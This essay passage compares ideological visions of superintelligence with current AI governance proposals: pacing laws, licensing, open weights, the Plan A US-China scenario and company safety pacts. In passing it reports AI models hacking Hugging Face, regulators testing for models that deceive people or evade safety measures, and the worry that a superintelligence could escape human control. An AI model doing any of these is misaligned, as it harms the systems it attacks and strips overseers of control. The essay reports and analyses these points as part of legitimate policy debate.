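Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300. A statement supported by 95 per cent of the larger group and 10 per cent of the smaller one has a majority of almost 70 per cent but scores only 0.095 (0.95 × 0.10). A statement with 60 per cent support in both groups has a smaller majority but ranks higher, with a score of 0.36. The rule protects minorities, but it also removes the statements the groups most disagree about. Participants proposed that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and also that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement made it into the public constitution, although the dispute between them is roughly the one between post-capitalists and libertarians.

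About half of the resulting constitution matched the rules Anthropic had already written. A small model trained on the public version was less biased on a standard test and about as capable as one trained on the company's own. The experiment showed that members of the public can write workable rules for a chatbot. Anthropic later wrote in its Claude 3 technical report that it had added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disabled people. The company wrote the much longer constitution of January 2026 itself. In August 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and changed some of its rules where respondents disagreed with them, but the company chose which changes to make.

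The same pattern would probably appear if such a system were applied to superintelligence. In June 2026, 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters surveyed for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, with almost no difference between the parties. A statement like that would score very well, but a company racing to build superintelligence and a campaigner for a permanent ban could both sign it.

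Ordinary people can settle difficult questions when a government gives them the power to do so. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen to resemble the electorate spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 hearing evidence on abortion, and 64 per cent of those voting recommended allowing it whatever the reason. In a referendum the following year, 66 per cent voted to repeal the constitutional ban. AI has helped with at least one such decision. In 2024 Taiwan invited about 450 citizens to discuss online scams in small video groups with an AI facilitator, and its parliament then passed a law requiring platforms to check who was paying for advertisements.

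Both countries had a parliament that could act on the result and courts that could enforce it. No institution could act on or enforce a worldwide decision on superintelligence, and even an assembly representative of all humanity would need governments to carry out its decision.

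## Which rules for AI each ideology supports now

Governments and companies are already making rules for the AI systems that might lead to superintelligence. In late 2026 they disagreed mainly about whether to slow AI development, whether to license models, whether developers may publish the weights of powerful models, whether one international project would be safer than many, and whether companies may agree with each other to hold back. If beliefs about life after the singularity have any practical influence, they should affect how people answer these questions.

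### Pace, pause or ban

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the technology company Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that once AI automates AI research, its capabilities may grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of this research.

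The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that this let people sign even if they thought it was too early to intervene. The signatories' reasons differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must slow a "deadly race" to survive, while Christian Ryan of Anthropic wanted American support for the effort to protect "the liberties of the free world".

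Amodei published his own call for slower AI development in September and outlined a law on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the law would require companies to assess risks before training or using an advanced model, give independent evaluators access, and meet safety thresholds before going further. The government could block models that failed independent tests. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

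The wait would slow development most if Good's feedback loop became fast. If a company took 180 days to build each generation, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle by half. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, the wait would reduce the number of generations from about 36 a year to fewer than four. The rule would not limit how much each generation improved on the last.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the first reason counts only against a pause that leaves China out, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everybody.

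Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different limit on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

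(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Developers could compare their models only by testing them on the same text, and any of them could cheat by training on that text. Perplexity is also a poor measure of what a model can do after further training in using tools, so OpenAI would combine it with other tests.

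Altman added that the limits could rise as human capabilities grow. Transhumanists could welcome this, because people who enhanced themselves could then build more intelligent machines without losing control of them.

A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence. Casar replied to Amodei that laws were better than blog posts. Yudkowsky also wants a ban, while right-wing accelerationists oppose both bans and limits on the speed of AI development.

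### Licences and the charge of capture

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article describes this as licensing in practice.

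Hassabis would make testing more formal. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* describes a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers fund and that regulates them under government supervision. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily up to 30 days before launch, and the reviews could later become compulsory. The body would test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around safety measures.

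Amodei wanted compulsory testing from the start. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that Anthropic's June framework would also require a risk report at least every six months and notice of serious security incidents within 15 days. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators.

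David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. For example, if compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, and all of it if the revenue is $20 million.

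Sacks also objects to delay. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a sympathetic article, quotes him calling a FINRA for AI a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for long queues. He expects China to win while American models are delayed.

The cost argument is weaker against Hassabis's plan, which exempts models that are not at the frontier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. A newcomer would face the full cost only when it approached the capabilities that worry regulators, although that is also when it would begin to threaten the leaders. If a regulator reviewed two models at a time and each review took 30 days, it could clear about 24 models a year, and a backlog would grow if companies submitted 30. Hiring more examiners would shorten the queue, and AI review has no equivalent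 of an 18-month drug trial that would make years of delay unavoidable.

Techno-progressives worry instead that companies will capture their regulators. Wood counts regulators that depend on money from the companies they oversee among his warning signs, and industry would fund the body Hassabis proposes. Mowshowitz doubts that even compulsory reports would achieve much. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate one as its real policy.

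Companies with similar visions also disagree about whether American states should make their own AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan by OpenAI to write recent laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then bar states from making their own laws. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause carelessly even when they obeyed the rules. Congress has shown little support for overriding state laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state regulation of AI.

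### Should anyone be able to download a powerful model?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot undo the release. Libertarians and accelerationists like open weights because they let people use AI without a company's or government's permission. Some socialists and anarchists support them because a model that anyone can copy is close to common property.

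In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, a hostile column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Wilcox (2026) argues that open models free small businesses from paying "tribute" to a few Silicon Valley gatekeepers, and that Anthropic's business depends on keeping its models closed. Safety campaigners answer that users can remove the guardrails from a downloaded model. A regulator can withdraw a closed model from sale, as the Commerce Department in effect did with Anthropic's, but it cannot withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded to their own computers.

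Pluralists have reasons both to support and to oppose open weights, because publishing a model's weights spreads power, which they want, but is also irreversible, and they usually avoid irreversible steps. Buterin's idea of favouring defenders is a partial solution for software flaws, which people can repair before the model is released, but not for a model that could help someone design a virus that has no vaccine.

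In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay calling open-source AI the path forward. In his 2025 letter on personal superintelligence, he still wanted everyone to have powerful AI but wrote that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open source".

### One international project or many separate ones

Good's shared machine under United Nations control has no close equivalent among current official proposals. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

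Hassabis endorsed the call the same day. Most of the ideologies could accept its central principle, though successionists and people who want a machine to govern could not. The principle does not specify which humans should be in control, so a Chinese official, a Silicon Valley founder and a trade unionist could all agree to it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, went much further in July 2026 with Plan A. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States makes only good decisions and other countries pursue their own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, sets out these steps:

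| Period | What happens in the plan |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move existing chips to data centres that both can inspect |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together, and everyone in the world can use them |
| 2033 to 2035 | As AI takes over most office work, a "citizen's dividend" rises from $25,000 to $1.6 million a person each year |
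| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause at the level of the best human experts and use these AIs to work out how to make more powerful ones safe |
| About 2040 | Once people are certain that AIs are aligned, they hand them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make ordinary policy |

The agreement has to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Only a few companies design or make advanced chips, so inspectors could watch new ones leave the factory. They would trace older chips through sales records and look for data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The forecasters estimate that inspectors would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way. They think a country that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion alone.

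That estimate is one reason the plan does not slow down further. Treaties also break down. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous system might eventually run on equipment too small for inspectors to find. The margin for error is narrow. If four times the computing power cut the time a cheat needed to a quarter, hiding 6 per cent of the chips instead of 1.5 per cent would cut that time from ten years to two and a half.

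Alexander says China would have reason to accept because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. The same reasoning makes an agreement less attractive to the United States, unless its leaders think they might lose control of their own systems. Amodei more modestly proposes talking with China about safety while continuing to limit chip exports. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller measure than joint control of chip factories.

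Plan A combines parts of several utopias. It has the public dividend that techno-progressives want, and annual growth above 100 per cent in some years, which Alexander presents as faster than accelerationists expect from their own policies. Its final step, the handover in 2040, comes close to Bostrom's singleton and conflicts with Burnham's principle. People could support the inspections of the 2020s without agreeing to the handover, but the forecasters want it because they do not trust governments to keep the agreement forever.

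### May companies agree to slow down?

OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. An agreement among the companies would solve this problem, but American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. Safety is a weak defence, since the Supreme Court in 1978 struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

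After Amodei's September essay, the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) published advice for companies in this position, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves. By early December, VandeHei and Allen saw no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

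The ideologies disagree about whether AI companies should be allowed to agree with each other to slow down. Many libertarians regard competition law as interference in private contracts and would allow such agreements if any company could refuse to join, though that freedom would make the agreements easy to undercut. Socialists have reason to see these agreements as cartels, and techno-progressives would want public officials to take part in the negotiations. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the cartel problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

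### Money and conviction

Many people in these disputes would profit from the rules they believe in. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. When the company went public in November, investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Amodei has also lobbied the Commerce Department and testified to Congress in favour of limits on chip exports to China. These limits fit his vision of a coalition of democracies and also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

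The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes what its organisers consider excessive AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, whom IEET counts as an emerging techno-progressive. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. According to Wilcox, Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, also helps fund grants for journalists who cover AI.

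The details of a proposal can show whether it serves its author. Amodei's plan includes audits and paperwork, which favour large companies, as Sacks says. It also includes a wait before using a new model to build the next one. That would constrain the leader first, because it reaches that point before anyone else, and would give its rivals time to catch up. Amodei also says that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That is better evidence of conviction than an essay, though a six-week delay hurts a leading company much less than one in danger of falling behind. Sacks's interest is equally plain, since lighter rules help the start-ups that technology investors buy.

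### Do opposed utopias lead to opposed rules?

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that visions of the future narrow the rules that governments consider. They compared one text from each of three camps:

- **Existential risk.** *The Problem* (2025), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts that superintelligence will probably destroy humanity. It calls for international coordination and an "off switch" with which governments could halt development.
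- **Acceleration.** Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* treats regulation as an obstacle.
- **Critical AI research.** The research philosophy that Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute published in 2022 puts affected communities in charge of research and defends their right to refuse harmful systems.

Oldenburg and Papyshev connect the critical camp with the European Union's AI Act, and fears of catastrophe with part of the work of Britain's AI Security Institute. They think Biden's 2023 order equated size with danger by singling out models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They see accelerationism in Trump's 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In their view, all three camps treat the future as fixed unless governments adopt one drastic remedy. They prefer rules that officials test on a small scale and revise.

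The visions do resemble the rules, but this does not show that they caused them. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. Two of their texts appeared too late to have directly influenced the rules, since the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and Biden signed his order two years before *The Problem* appeared. One text for each camp is also a small sample. They cite a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable despite their very different politics.

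The Trump administration is a strong counterexample. It took office promising to remove barriers to AI, but within 18 months it had forced a company to withdraw its best models. Events and intelligence about particular dangers seem to have influenced the administration more than its general view of technology.

People with opposed utopias often support the same rule. An adviser to the Pope and Steve Bannon, the nationalist former adviser to Trump, both signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Sanders, on the left, also wants to ban it. But people who hope for the same future disagree about the rules. Wood wants a pause, while Hughes wants public investment to speed up AGI. Yudkowsky wants development to stop, while Alexander supports a plan that leads to superintelligence. Altman said on 30 November that he loves technological acceleration "but I love people more", and asked for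 limits that Andreessen would reject.

A simple calculation explains much of this pattern. Suppose a delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by r but means losing a share d of everything a person hopes for from the future. The delay is then roughly worthwhile if r is greater than d. The result depends heavily on the person's forecast of r, but not on whether they hope for common ownership or free markets, because extinction would prevent both.

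Ideology mainly affects d, which depends on whose lives count. About 60 million people, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive, die each year. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and thinks AI could prevent all those deaths, should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who hopes for a civilisation that lasts a billion years loses almost nothing by waiting a year, so almost any reduction in risk is enough. Beliefs about future generations therefore separate supporters of a pause from opponents more than beliefs about property do.

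The other rules depend more directly on ideology, because they determine who holds power. The table gives the position of each group's best-known supporters. Where they have not addressed a rule, it gives the answer that follows most naturally from their principles.

| Position | Slow AI development? | License powerful models? | Allow open weights? | One international project? | Let companies agree limits? |
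|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-progressive | Divided between a pause and public investment | Yes, through public regulators | Divided between access and safety | No, but stronger international bodies | Only under public supervision |
| Post-capitalist | Mostly no, since they want full automation | Yes, or public ownership instead | Yes, as common property | Possibly, under democratic control | No, because it is a cartel |
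| Libertarian | No | No, use liability and insurance | Yes | No | Yes, if any company can refuse |
| Right-accelerationist | No | No | Mostly yes | No | No |
| Single-authority | Yes, until the goals are right | Yes, as a first step | No | Yes | Yes, until an authority exists |
| Pluralist | Yes, during the most dangerous period | Yes, with checks on the regulator | Divided, because it spreads power but is irreversible | No, prefer treaties among several powers | Yes, if the terms are public |
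| Posthuman | Divided over whether successors would be conscious | Sutton's followers say no | Mostly yes | No | No settled view |
| Corporate | Yes, but without a pause | Yes, though they disagree about who should run it | Mostly no for the strongest models | No, but shared standards | Yes, with government approval |
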